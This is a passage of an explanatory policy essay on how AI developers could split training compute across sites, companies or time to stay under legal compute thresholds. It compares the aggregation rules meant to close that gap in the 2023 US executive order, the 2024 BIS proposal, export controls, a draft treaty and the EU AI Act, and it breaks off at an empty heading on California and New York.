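# Splitting AI compute across sites and companies to stay under thresholds, and the aggregation rules that answer it

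## How compute thresholds work and why dividing the hardware defeats them

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips working at once. Lawmakers have begun to use the amount of computing to decide which developers have public duties, such as conducting safety evaluations or reporting incidents. A compute threshold is the amount of computing power or total computation above which such a duty applies.

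Compute thresholds use computation as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which are harder to measure. More capable models could cause extreme harm, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that they are likely to have dangerous capabilities nobody has yet observed. A law cannot easily attach a duty to an unobserved capability. Computing power is easier to regulate because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it is detectable, excludable (a government can keep it from someone) and quantifiable in ways that training data and the capabilities themselves are not.

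A law that sets a threshold in operations per second must also specify which chips count toward it. If it counts each building separately, a developer with three buildings may fall below the threshold in all of them. Other fields of law, such as those covering cash deposits and factory emissions, met the same problem long ago. They usually address it with an aggregation rule, which determines when to add nominally separate things together before comparing the total with the threshold.

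### Operations and operations per second

Compute thresholds measure two different quantities, and the similar-looking powers of ten make them easy to confuse.

One kind of threshold applies to the total computation used to train a model, wherever it happens and on however many machines. It is counted in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, lists the main examples. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train with more than 10^26. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, at a reported 3.8 × 10^25, falls between the two. A developer can estimate the figure before starting, because for the standard kind of language model it is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers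 that make up the model) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. INTELLECT-1, a model that volunteers trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 10^22, the figure in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

The other quantity is the capacity of a cluster, a set of AI chips that a rule counts as one unit because of where they are or how they are connected. Capacity is measured in operations per second, and the duty applies whether or not anyone is training on the hardware. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set its threshold at 10^20 operations per second. Scher and colleagues, whose proposed international agreement Rahman discusses, would set a far lower threshold and require registration of every cluster above the equivalent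 of 16 H100s. The H100 is an NVIDIA chip that has become a common unit for measuring computing capacity.

Time connects the two quantities:

total operations = capacity × share of capacity in use × seconds

A cluster with a capacity of exactly 10^20 operations per second does 3 × 10^19 useful operations each second if it puts 30% of that capacity to useful work, the share Epoch AI assumes for a large data centre. At that rate, it passes the European threshold in about four days and the Californian one in about 39.

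Dividing the hardware affects run thresholds and capacity thresholds differently. A run threshold, read literally, counts all the operations in a run, wherever they are performed. If three sites each perform a third of a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, the run still totals 3 × 10^26 operations. But division hides the total from outsiders, and perhaps from the owners of the separate sites, none of whom sees more than a third. A capacity threshold is easier to defeat because division changes the quantity the law measures. If a developer splits a cluster above the threshold into three that each fall below it, none of them is covered unless the rule adds them together. Without such a rule, the developer could publish the whole arrangement and still have no obligations under the threshold.

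Remote attestation is one proposed way for a regulator to learn either number. The hardware signs a statement about its identity, configuration or activity, which a distant party can check. The chip carries a secret key from the factory. A verifier sends it a random number, and the chip returns that number with a report of, for instance, its model and firmware, all signed with the key. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. A regulator could in principle count a cluster's chips this way without visiting it, and more ambitious schemes would have the hardware sign a record of the work it did. Such schemes are some way off. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites an estimate of two to four years to build the necessary technology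 into AI chips. A chip's signature also doesn't show who owns the building or who is paying for the compute.

### Dividing by site, by owner and by time

A developer can split its chips between two or more sites. If a legal threshold applies to the chips in a single data centre, each site then has its own total.

A company can divide its compute among legal entities without moving any chips. A subsidiary might own some of the hardware and a joint venture the rest, or a single customer might rent through several accounts at one cloud company or from several cloud companies. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) mentions that a customer might break up a workload across cloud accounts, providers or computing clusters. This matters most where the duty falls on a company, or where a cloud provider has to report on each customer.

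Division by time splits one long job into a series of shorter ones. In the sequence Seferis and Fist describe, each job continues training the model that the previous job left partly trained, each stays under the reporting line, and together they do what the single job would have done. This reduces the computation per job but need not change the capacity in use at any moment, so the method is relevant to rules that apply a threshold to each job.

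Seferis and Fist call the practice compute structuring, and define it as splitting or modifying computing workloads "for the purpose of avoiding regulation". The word comes from finance, where structuring means breaking a large transaction into small ones so that none triggers a report to the authorities. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) had already compared the practice to money laundering. It noted that a single cloud provider can see across its own data centres fairly easily, but several providers have trouble combining their records.

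The definition of structuring includes a purpose, so three jobs on three sites count as structuring only if the developer arranged them that way to escape a duty. Computation is also harder to divide than cash. Ten thousand dollars keeps its full value when divided among three envelopes, but a training run divided among three distant sites loses some efficiency and takes a good deal of engineering. Even so, some developers with no duty to avoid divide their training runs this way.

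### Why ordinary training runs span several sites

The main reason to split training across sites is electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest training runs well above 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, US requests to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single large customer that might go bankrupt. Few places can supply that much power, so it is easier to find several smaller sites in different grid regions.

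Data parallelism makes this possible. Each site holds a full copy of the model, and at each training step the developer divides a batch of data among the sites. Each site uses its share to compute a gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how the model's parameters should change. The sites exchange and combine their gradients, then apply the same update to every copy, so the copies stay identical. The copies can be in different buildings, but the exchange must be fast because it happens at every step and the chips may sit idle until it finishes.

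Epoch AI calculated what it would take to split an extremely large training run of 10 gigawatts across 23 sites connected by 4,800 kilometres of dedicated fibre. Each training step would involve about five seconds of computing. A signal takes five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so it would cross the whole network in 24 milliseconds. With enough fibre, the sites could complete each exchange of data in a quarter of a second. The network would cost about $410 million, adding less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

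For those without dedicated fibre there is low-communication training, a family of methods in which groups of chips exchange updates rarely, so that slower links suffice. The best known is DiLoCo, from Google DeepMind. Each of M groups trains alone for H steps on its own data. It then reports the difference between the parameters it started with, θ_start, and those it ended with, θ_m. The method averages these differences,

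Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m),

treats the average as if it were one large gradient, updates the shared model with it and sends the result back to every group. The groups now communicate once every H steps, which cuts the traffic by a factor of H. In the original experiments H could rise to 500 with only a small loss of performance, Epoch AI reports, but the loss grows with the number of groups: going from one group to eight is equivalent to having 1.5 times less computation.

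A newer version was designed to cope with chip failures rather than distance. When all chips must work in step, one failure can stop the whole run, and in a very large cluster some chip is nearly always failing. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team therefore let groups of chips run independently, with a central synchronizer that waits only for a minimum number of groups. In the simulations of *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a system of 2.4 million chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single unit and 86% of the time when divided into sixteen. The team also trained a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), the links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centres provide. The model was small by the standards of leading models, so the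 result shows that the method works over real distances but not how efficient it would be at the largest scale.

Leading developers were training across sites well before this. Kryś and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 as examples, though neither company has published the distances involved. Epoch AI adds Gemini 2.5, which Google trained across several nearby buildings, and an NVIDIA test with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft has gone furthest in building infrastructure for multi-site training. Its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta share a dedicated wide-area network, for which the company laid or acquired 120,000 miles of fibre, and it plans to connect more sites. A manager quoted in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the networked sites support a single job. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025)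 explains that large training jobs are outgrowing the power and space of any single facility.

By November 2026, power and cooling limits across the industry were pushing clusters of more than 100,000 AI chips past single data centres, and Google, Cisco and Marvell were all working on networking to join regions together, according to Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus wherever they can get the power, because a single site is simpler to run and better suited to training methods that need heavy communication.

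Division alone therefore does not show evasion. Microsoft advertises training runs spread over several states, and the other two kinds of division have innocent explanations as well. OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger technology companies to build their data centres, in part, Epoch AI suggests, because utilities fear that a young company will default. One company may therefore own hardware that another uses in the normal course of business. Training has also changed from a single job into several kinds of work, as Microsoft observes, with pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each making its own demands, so an honest developer's records would also show a sequence of separate jobs. Enforcing a rule against structuring requires evidence of purpose beyond the layout of the hardware. A rule that adds up the parts regardless of purpose avoids that problem, but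 applying it requires deciding which parts belong together.

### How serious is the problem?

Researchers disagree here, and inconsistent terms add to the confusion. Some writers use "decentralized training" both for a large company linking its own data centres and for thousands of volunteers pooling spare chips over the internet. Kryś and colleagues propose reserving "distributed" for training that a central entity coordinates across distant sites, and "decentralised" for community efforts that nobody controls. The two raise different concerns. Multi-site training, meaning one training run on chips in two or more places, covers both.

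*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, published in the newsletter Hyperdimensional in the months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models in 2024, is an early warning that multi-site training weakens compute thresholds. The newsletter had already questioned thresholds for two other reasons. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold catches more and more small firms. Developers also get more capability out of each operation, so a threshold that rises to spare those firms misses models that matter. Proposals at the time would have required data centres to verify the identity of customers who rented enough computing to train a large model. The essay argues that such a rule shows anyone who wants to avoid it exactly how to do so, by splitting the run into pieces, perhaps as few as three or four, and keeping each below the threshold at any one facility.

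The essay conceded that much was unknown, including whether a run could span different kinds of chip or data centres belonging to different companies. Douillard has since reported mixing chip generations in one run with no loss of quality, which settles the first question, at least for Google's own hardware. On the second, INTELLECT-1 had many contributors but was a tiny run. In Rahman's simulation, a well-resourced developer could reach regulated scales of training with units each smaller than any proposed registration size, though at a higher cost, which in one case was about three times that of a single cluster.

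Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who both study the governance of computing, told the news site Transformer that the fears are overstated. In its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only around a dozen companies own data centres that could supply the computing for a leading model, even across several locations, so governments can track their chip purchases. Cloud providers know who rents large amounts of capacity from them and could share that information. The remaining option, building many sites in secret, would require large sums of money, scarce chips and fibre works that are hard to miss.

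According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs over the open internet used about a thousandth of the computation of the leading models at the end of 2025. Their computation was growing about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. If both trends held, the gap would close in five and a half years. But Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather enough chips to sustain that growth, and does not expect them to catch up this decade.

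Transformer's article itself points out a weakness in the ownership argument. The argument fits pre-training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text and the chips must exchange updates constantly. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training rewards the better attempts, needs less traffic between chips and is therefore easier to spread over small sites. As developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, large buildings and conspicuous fibre works become less reliable signs.

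Even if Heim and Pilz are right about ownership, as they probably are for the very largest runs, their argument shows only that a government can find out who has the chips. A developer whose clusters each fall below the threshold has no duty to register unless a rule adds them together, even if the authorities know where every cluster is. Concentrated ownership makes such an aggregation rule easier to enforce but does not replace it. Kryś and colleagues judge that low-communication methods have made parallel structuring significantly more feasible, but are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. Seferis and Fist are fairly optimistic that cloud records could expose an attempt, though detection is not at issue when the developer conceals nothing.

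### The three-site example

A hypothetical case makes it possible to compare rules on the same facts. In it, the law requires registration of any cluster above 10^20 operations per second, and a developer splits one training run across three sites, each with 40,000 H100s.

| Site | Who owns it | Distance from Site A | Connection to Site A | Capacity (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
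| A | The developer | – | – | 7.9 × 10^19 |
| B | A joint venture in which the developer holds 45% | 3 km | Private fibre | 7.9 × 10^19 |
| C | An independent cloud company, which rents all of it to the developer | 900 km | A telecom carrier's link | 7.9 × 10^19 |

Each site is about a fifth below the threshold. Together they can perform about 2.4 × 10^20 operations per second, more than twice the threshold, and any two of them would exceed it. The total of 120,000 chips is plausible for a serious developer and far below the roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimated for the biggest single data centres at the end of 2025.

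The capacities count "dense" operations on 8-bit numbers, the compact format that these chips process fastest. NVIDIA also quotes a rate twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers because they are zero. At that rate every site would exceed the threshold on its own, so a capacity threshold has to specify how operations are counted before the question of adding sites together arises.

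The run is large by any standard now in law. At 30% utilisation, the three sites together would pass 10^26 operations in about 16 days, and Site A alone would need about 49. A run threshold therefore applies to the developer if someone counts the whole run. The capacity threshold applies to nobody unless a rule combines at least two of the sites, and the plausible criteria for combining them give different results. A distance test would combine A and B but leave out C. A majority-ownership test would combine none of them, because the developer owns less than half of B and no part of C. A test based on who uses the chips would combine all three, but a regulator would need to see the rental contract for C and know what B was running. A test based on connection speed would probably favour combining A and B, although a signal crosses the 900 kilometres to C in about 4.5 milliseconds, which is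 trivial compared with a training step that lasts seconds.

The motive is also unclear from these facts. The developer may have split the hardware to stay under the 10^20 threshold. It may just as easily have run out of power at Site A, found a partner with land nearby, and rented the rest from a cloud company that had 40,000 chips available.

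## Three definitions of a cluster, and what each leaves out

The threshold in the three-site example, 10^20 operations per second, comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Any such threshold needs a rule for which machines to count together. The order counted those in a single data centre. US export controls count those within a fixed volume of space, and a draft treaty from 2025 counts chips together if they are close to one another, well connected or working on the same job.

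### The 2023 order: a single data centre

The order told the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster", including its location and total computing power. The department was to write the technical definition and keep it up to date. Until it did, section 4.2(b) of the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), to give the order its title, supplied a provisional definition with three conditions:

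- the machines are "physically co-located in a single datacenter";
- "data center networking" of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) connects them "transitively", meaning directly or through other machines;
- their theoretical maximum capacity for training AI is 10^20 operations per second.

Under this definition, a cluster had to be in one place, have fast enough links between its machines, and reach the capacity threshold. Sites A, B and C are in different places, so each counts separately and falls below the threshold, however fast the links between them are.

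The order defines 33 terms, but "datacenter" isn't one of them. Two halls under one roof are surely one data centre, and two buildings 3 km apart are probably two. A campus of several buildings with a shared power supply could be counted either way, and Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings of roughly this kind. The uncertainty matters for a developer with several medium-sized sites. It hardly matters for the very largest sites, because the capacity threshold is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s and the biggest single data centres had six times that by the end of 2025.

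The capacity condition also has a gap, because it does not specify whether NVIDIA's higher rate, which relies on skipping zeros, counts as the "theoretical maximum". If the department had accepted that rate, each of the three sites would have been reportable on its own. The wording would also have supported a reply from the developer that the maximum was for training AI, which rarely uses this shortcut.

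The single-site condition was a bigger weakness in section 4.2(c), which dealt with foreign customers of American cloud companies. That section called for regulations requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. Until a better test was set, a model was considered to have that potential if it both took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster that met the three conditions above. In a lawyer's note in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Harned pointed out that this test depended on a single data centre and warned that distributed training might avoid it.

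Suppose the developer in the example is foreign and rents all three sites from American cloud companies. Its run passes 10^26 operations, but the model falls outside the definition. The model would also fall outside it if the developer used only Site A, which is below the capacity threshold and could reach 10^26 operations by running for longer. For developers' own reports, section 4.2(b) of the order set a separate threshold of 10^26 operations for models, with no condition about where the training took place, so an American developer would have had to report the run but not the hardware.

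### The 2024 proposal: links without a location

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have had to notify the Bureau each quarter if they planned, within six months, to conduct a training run above 10^26 operations or to acquire a large cluster. The Bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The proposed rule's definition of a cluster differed from the order's in several ways.

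| | Order (2023) | Proposal (2024) | Effect on the three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | A single data centre | No condition | Separate sites can count together |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Sites joined at 200 Gbit/s, for example, drop out |
| NVIDIA's higher rate | Not addressed | Excluded | Each site alone is clearly below the line |
| A multiplication followed by an addition | Not addressed | Two operations | Confirms the figure of 7.9 × 10^19 per site |
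| Who reports | Any company, individual or organisation | Each "covered U.S. person" | No one person clearly holds all three |

Removing the location condition makes the biggest difference. If the fibre between A and B qualifies, the two sites form one cluster with a capacity of about 1.6 × 10^20, well over the threshold. Harned notes that SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed, also dropped the location condition but used the order's figures for speed and capacity.

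The higher link speed has the opposite effect. It exempts sites with slower connections, which are the sites low-communication training was designed for. Google trained a model across four American regions over links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, and even the order's 100 Gbit/s is at least twenty times that. A high speed requirement covers chips that exchange gradients at every step but misses the methods that make a run easiest to divide.

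The word "transitively" matters inside a data centre because most machines there connect through switches, not by direct cable. Between sites, it means that if A has fast enough links to both B and C, all three belong to one set, even if B and C have no direct link. If the link between A and C were too slow, only A and B would belong to the same set.

Deciding what is fast enough is harder, because thousands of machines share the same cable. A single 400 Gbit/s link between A and B exceeds the proposed speed threshold, but divided among the 40,000 chips at Site A, it gives each chip 10 megabits per second, slower than many home connections. Four separate 100 Gbit/s links exceed the threshold together but not individually. The proposal did not specify whether to measure one cable, all the cables together or each machine's share, and the Bureau would have needed to settle that before it could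 decide when to add up sites.

"Data center networking" is also unclear. It could mean the type of network used inside a data centre, or any network between machines that happen to be in data centres. The private fibre to B might satisfy either reading, but the telecom carrier's link to C probably satisfies only the broader one. Microsoft calls its connection between Wisconsin and Atlanta a wide-area network, although it built the connection so that distant sites could work on one job. The Bureau wrote only "networking" in the explanatory part of its notice, but the text of the regulation, which would normally prevail, uses the longer phrase.

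Neither reading is satisfactory. The narrow one brings back much of the single-site condition that the Bureau had just removed. The broad one has no obvious limit once indirect connections count. Cloud companies join their own data centres with very fast links and connect their networks to one another's, so an official who read the definition literally could combine much of the industry's hardware into a single cluster. The order's location condition prevented this, though it was too strict.

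The proposal placed the duty to report a cluster on a "covered U.S. person", meaning any US citizen or permanent resident, any person in the United States, or any entity organised under US law, including its foreign branches. The law firm Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* notes that the proposal does not mention subsidiaries. This matters because a foreign branch is legally part of the American company, whereas a foreign subsidiary is usually a separate company under foreign law.

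Ownership would be a problem even if everyone in the three-site example were American. The connected sites may form a cluster above the threshold, but the developer owns only Site A outright, and no single company clearly possesses the whole cluster. The Bureau's best argument would have been that the developer was "developing" the cluster by linking the sites, and without a rule for affiliates, much would have depended on how that word was interpreted.

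The proposal never took effect. During the comment period, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to the burden of quarterly reports and asked for annual ones. President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, before the Bureau adopted a final rule. The European and Californian thresholds in force in late 2026 are based on the number of operations in a training run, and those rules do not require anyone to register a cluster.

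### Export controls: capacity within a volume of space

One cluster-level definition has legal force, though it governs suppliers. An exporter needs a US licence to supply many kinds of equipment for a supercomputer in China or another country under a US arms embargo. As of August 2026, Bureau of Industry and Security regulations define a supercomputer as a computing "system" with at least 100 petaflops of capacity in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second.

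That space is about the size of a cube 35 feet (10.6 metres) on each side. The Bureau based it on a floor plan of 6,400 square feet with racks 6.5 feet high. The space can include the empty floor between racks and extend over adjacent storeys, so racks separated by an aisle or a ceiling can still be part of one supercomputer.

An inspector can apply most of this definition with a floor plan and a list of parts. It doesn't require a particular link speed or common ownership. A "system" is any combination of equipment that operates together to perform a function, so if two companies put their racks side by side and ran them as one machine, the racks would count together.

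This definition's weakness is that it excludes computers spread across distant sites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) says that a supercomputer typically has thousands of processor cores in one location with a high-speed connection between them, and that computers joined over long distances through the internet do not meet the definition. That is a sensible description of the machines used for scientific simulation, but low-communication training makes it possible to train AI models on distant computers connected over the internet.

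Even so, each site in the example is a supercomputer without being added to the others. NVIDIA rates an H100 at about 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so roughly 1,500 of them reach the 100-petaflop threshold, and each site has 40,000. One company complained to the Bureau that the threshold was not difficult to reach and could bring even an ordinary laptop under the controls if someone used it in a supercomputer. The Bureau replied that the technical limits were clear.

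The same volume would work badly with the order's higher threshold. Its 6,400 square feet can hold 400 racks of the size the Bureau assumed, if they are packed without gaps. To reach 10^20 operations per second, an operator would have to fit about 125 H100s into each rack, far more than is usual. The definition would therefore miss most undivided data centres above the order's threshold. A definition based on volume needs either a low capacity threshold or a much larger volume, and as the volume grows it eventually becomes a test of distance between buildings.

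### Performance density: a measure that survives division

The Bureau faced a similar problem with individual chips. Its October 2022 controls covered chips that both performed well above a set level and exchanged data quickly with other chips. *BIS 2023 Update Explainer*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recounts how NVIDIA designed versions for the Chinese market that stayed under the speed limit. In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the speed condition and added a measure called performance density. The new measure was partly meant to stop buyers from replacing a restricted chip with several smaller ones that were equally powerful together.

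The measure starts from a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the numbers in bits

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,840. On 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations, each on numbers half as long, so its TPP is essentially the same. The executive order did not adjust for number length, so a cluster's capacity under the order could double or halve depending on the number format chosen.

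Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The most tightly controlled category includes any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

A hypothetical chip with a TPP of 8,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 10. If a manufacturer replaces it with four smaller chips, each with a TPP of 2,000, they all fall below the 4,800 threshold. But each has an area of 200 square millimetres, also a quarter of the original, so the density is still 10 and all four remain under control. This protection ends below a TPP of 1,600, where density makes no difference.

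A density threshold would work less well for clusters than for chips, because a cluster's density costs less to lower. A manufacturer can lower a chip's density only by using more silicon for the same performance, which makes the chip worse value. A developer can lower a cluster's density by spreading it over more land, as some already do to find enough power. A cluster rule could instead use the performance of each chip, which does not change when a developer moves it to another site, but that rule would also cover a single H100 in a university laboratory.

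The chip rule restricted a chip only if it exceeded two limits, one of them on connection speed, so NVIDIA could lawfully sell powerful chips that stayed below one limit. The 2024 proposal had the same structure, since it covered a cluster only if its links were fast enough.

### The draft treaty: three alternative tests

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI until it can be made safe, took the opposite approach in a draft treaty of November 2025. Under the text by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, governments would have to bring every "covered chip cluster" into a declared and monitored facility. The size limit is 16 H100-equivalents, around three thousand times lower than the order's threshold. Chips form a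 networked cluster if they pass any one of three tests:

- **Location:** they are physically co-located.
- **Bandwidth:** the links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- **Workload:** they are "networked to perform workloads together".

Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip threshold partly by calculating how much computation so few chips could do. Running at half their capacity on 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the level at which monitoring of training runs begins under the draft. They would need two years to reach 10^24, the level at which the draft prohibits training runs. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists were unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. The bandwidth figure has a similar rationale, because few internet connections outside data centres are that fast.

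Each of the three sites is 2,500 times this size limit, so each is a covered cluster on its own and there is no need to add them together. The structure of the definitions is easier to compare if we keep the treaty's tests but use the order's capacity threshold of 10^20. The location test then leaves the sites separate, assuming that buildings 3 km apart are not co-located. The bandwidth test very likely combines A and B, and may or may not include C. The workload test combines all three because they are part of one training run.

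The order's tests were cumulative: a cluster had to satisfy every one. A developer could escape by failing whichever was cheapest to fail, and opening a second site was enough. The treaty's tests are alternatives, so a developer has to fail all of them at once. If c(L), c(B) and c(W) are the costs of avoiding the location, bandwidth and workload tests, and the same three tests are used in both ways, the cost of escape is roughly

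cumulative tests: the smallest of c(L), c(B) and c(W)

alternative tests: c(L) + c(B) + c(W)

The sum is approximate, since moving chips apart may also slow the links between them. But c(W) differs in kind from the other two, because a developer can change the location of its chips or the speed of its links and still train the same model. To fall outside the workload test, it has to stop using the sites for a single job, which gives up the advantage of having them all.

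The revised draft also covers any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s, even if the chips are slow. Scher and colleagues added this rule to prevent illicit distributed training. In ordinary data parallelism every site holds a full copy of the model, so a cap on each site's memory limits the size of the model that many small sites can train together. The draft also has an anti-avoidance clause, which forbids governments to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" in order to take them out of the definition. This clause fits a developer that builds on three sites from the start less well than one that breaks up a cluster after the treaty takes effect, because the first developer never had a single cluster to break up.

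### What the workload test costs in certainty

The three alternative tests make the definition broad by design, but the draft's wording makes it broader than it should be. The definition covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the size limit, and the tests explain only "networked cluster." Read literally, it covers any 17 H100s in the world, even if they are unconnected. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, since another article lets small stocks remain unmonitored as long as nobody combines or networks them. A legislature that borrowed the definition would need to fix it.

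The bandwidth test adds up all the links, which resolves the question about them that the Commerce Department left open. But the total grows with the number of machines. A hundred unrelated computers, each with a 1 Gbit/s home connection, might together exceed 25 Gbit/s without ever having exchanged data. Counting only the bandwidth that machines actually use would avoid this result, but the test would then depend on how the equipment is used as well as what is installed.

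The workload test already depends on behaviour. Three sites that exchange gradients are clearly performing a workload together. In reinforcement learning, one site might generate attempts at a task while another updates the model, and that probably counts too. It is less clear whether a site counts if it only prepares training data or tests each finished version. The phrase "networked to perform" might even cover sites that could work together but have not yet done so.

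Whether sites form a cluster can also change from week to week. A developer might rent Site C for only a month, creating a cluster that exists in March and is gone by April. Under the draft, governments would update their registers every 90 days, so they could miss it. The cloud company that owns C can easily find out where its building is and how fast its connections are, but it may not know what its customer is running at A and B. In that case, it could not tell from its own records whether it owned part of a covered cluster.

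For a domestic law, the simplest solution is to place the workload-based duty on the developer, who knows which machines its training run uses. Owners could remain responsible for location and link speed, which they can check. The draft treaty doesn't have to make this choice because it binds governments, which can demand records and inspect buildings.

A regulator could also try dropping the workload test and lowering the size limit until the pieces of a divided cluster are too small to be useful. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers this response to distributed training, but suggests that a memory limit might be enough, and warns that a lower size limit would make tracking harder and more intrusive. Scher and colleagues think authorities could find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect real difficulty finding those with fewer than 100.

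*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites the most sceptical argument, from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance. He maintains that AI computing is "just distributed computing" and that controlling it would require controlling distributed computing in general, which he regards as unrealistic at best. His objection is strong against a limit of 16 chips, where a workload test could bring thousands of small networks under supervision. It is weaker against the order's threshold, because no one would have to ask whether machines were working together unless their combined capacity reached about 50,000 H100s, and there are few companies to ask.

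## How AI laws add up companies and training computation

The European and Californian thresholds are based on the number of operations used to train a model, so spreading chips across more buildings doesn't help a developer stay under them. Lawmakers still have to decide which computation counts toward one model and, in the American laws, which companies count as one developer.

### What counts in Europe

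Article 51(2) of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the cumulative computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider then has to assess and reduce the model's risks unless it rebuts the presumption. The article sets no conditions on where the machines are, who owns them or how fast their connections are.

Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act's preamble, "cumulative" computation includes computation used in all activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", including pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) similarly include all computation that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates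 100 synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, it counts the computation used to generate all 100. If it builds on the parameters of an existing model, it also counts the computation used to train them. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Commission's guidelines also cover training that is split over time. The Commission considers a model's life to begin with its large pre-training run, and treats any later development by the provider, or on the provider's behalf, as work on the same model. If a provider splits training into ten short jobs, each continuing from the last, the computation from all ten is therefore added together. It is less clear what happens when a different company takes over a half-trained model. The rule about existing parameters suggests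 that the second company should include the first company's computation, but the guidelines have separate provisions for companies that modify other people's models.

The provider must add up the training computation. The Act defines a provider as anyone who develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Because the definition includes the words "has one developed", a company that pays contractors to do the training still has this duty. The duty also applies if the provider owns none of the chips.

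The Commission also expects providers to estimate a model's training compute before the main run starts, since large runs need planning. Once a provider knows that the model will cross the threshold, it has at most two weeks to notify the Commission. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking the compute it actually uses. One of the guidelines' two methods for calculating compute multiplies the hardware's capacity by the share in use and the time in seconds. If the number of chips changes, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results, so a site rented for only ten days still counts toward the total.

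The estimate need only be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A provider could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a run that used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. That tolerance is reasonable for a forecast, but it makes the threshold less exact than the figure in the Act suggests.

The total excludes computation used for safety testing, for failed experiments that only people learned from, and for training auxiliary models, such as those that score another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The exclusion most relevant to splitting is that when a developer distills a model, training it to imitate a "parent" model, the computation that trained the parent need not count. Suppose a developer spends 5 × 10^25 operations on a parent and 5 × 10^24 on distilling a smaller model from it. Computation used to generate private training data with the parent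 counts toward the smaller model's total. Without that addition, the smaller model is below the threshold, even though it inherits some of the parent's ability. The presumption applies to the parent if the developer sells both models, but might apply to neither if it sells only the smaller one.

The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, whatever its operation count. A developer that stays under 10^25 operations therefore avoids the automatic presumption but may still have the duties. To rebut the presumption, a developer above the threshold must show that its model lacks such capabilities or otherwise poses no systemic risk. It cannot rely on safeguards it has added, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the argument.

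### What counts in California and New York

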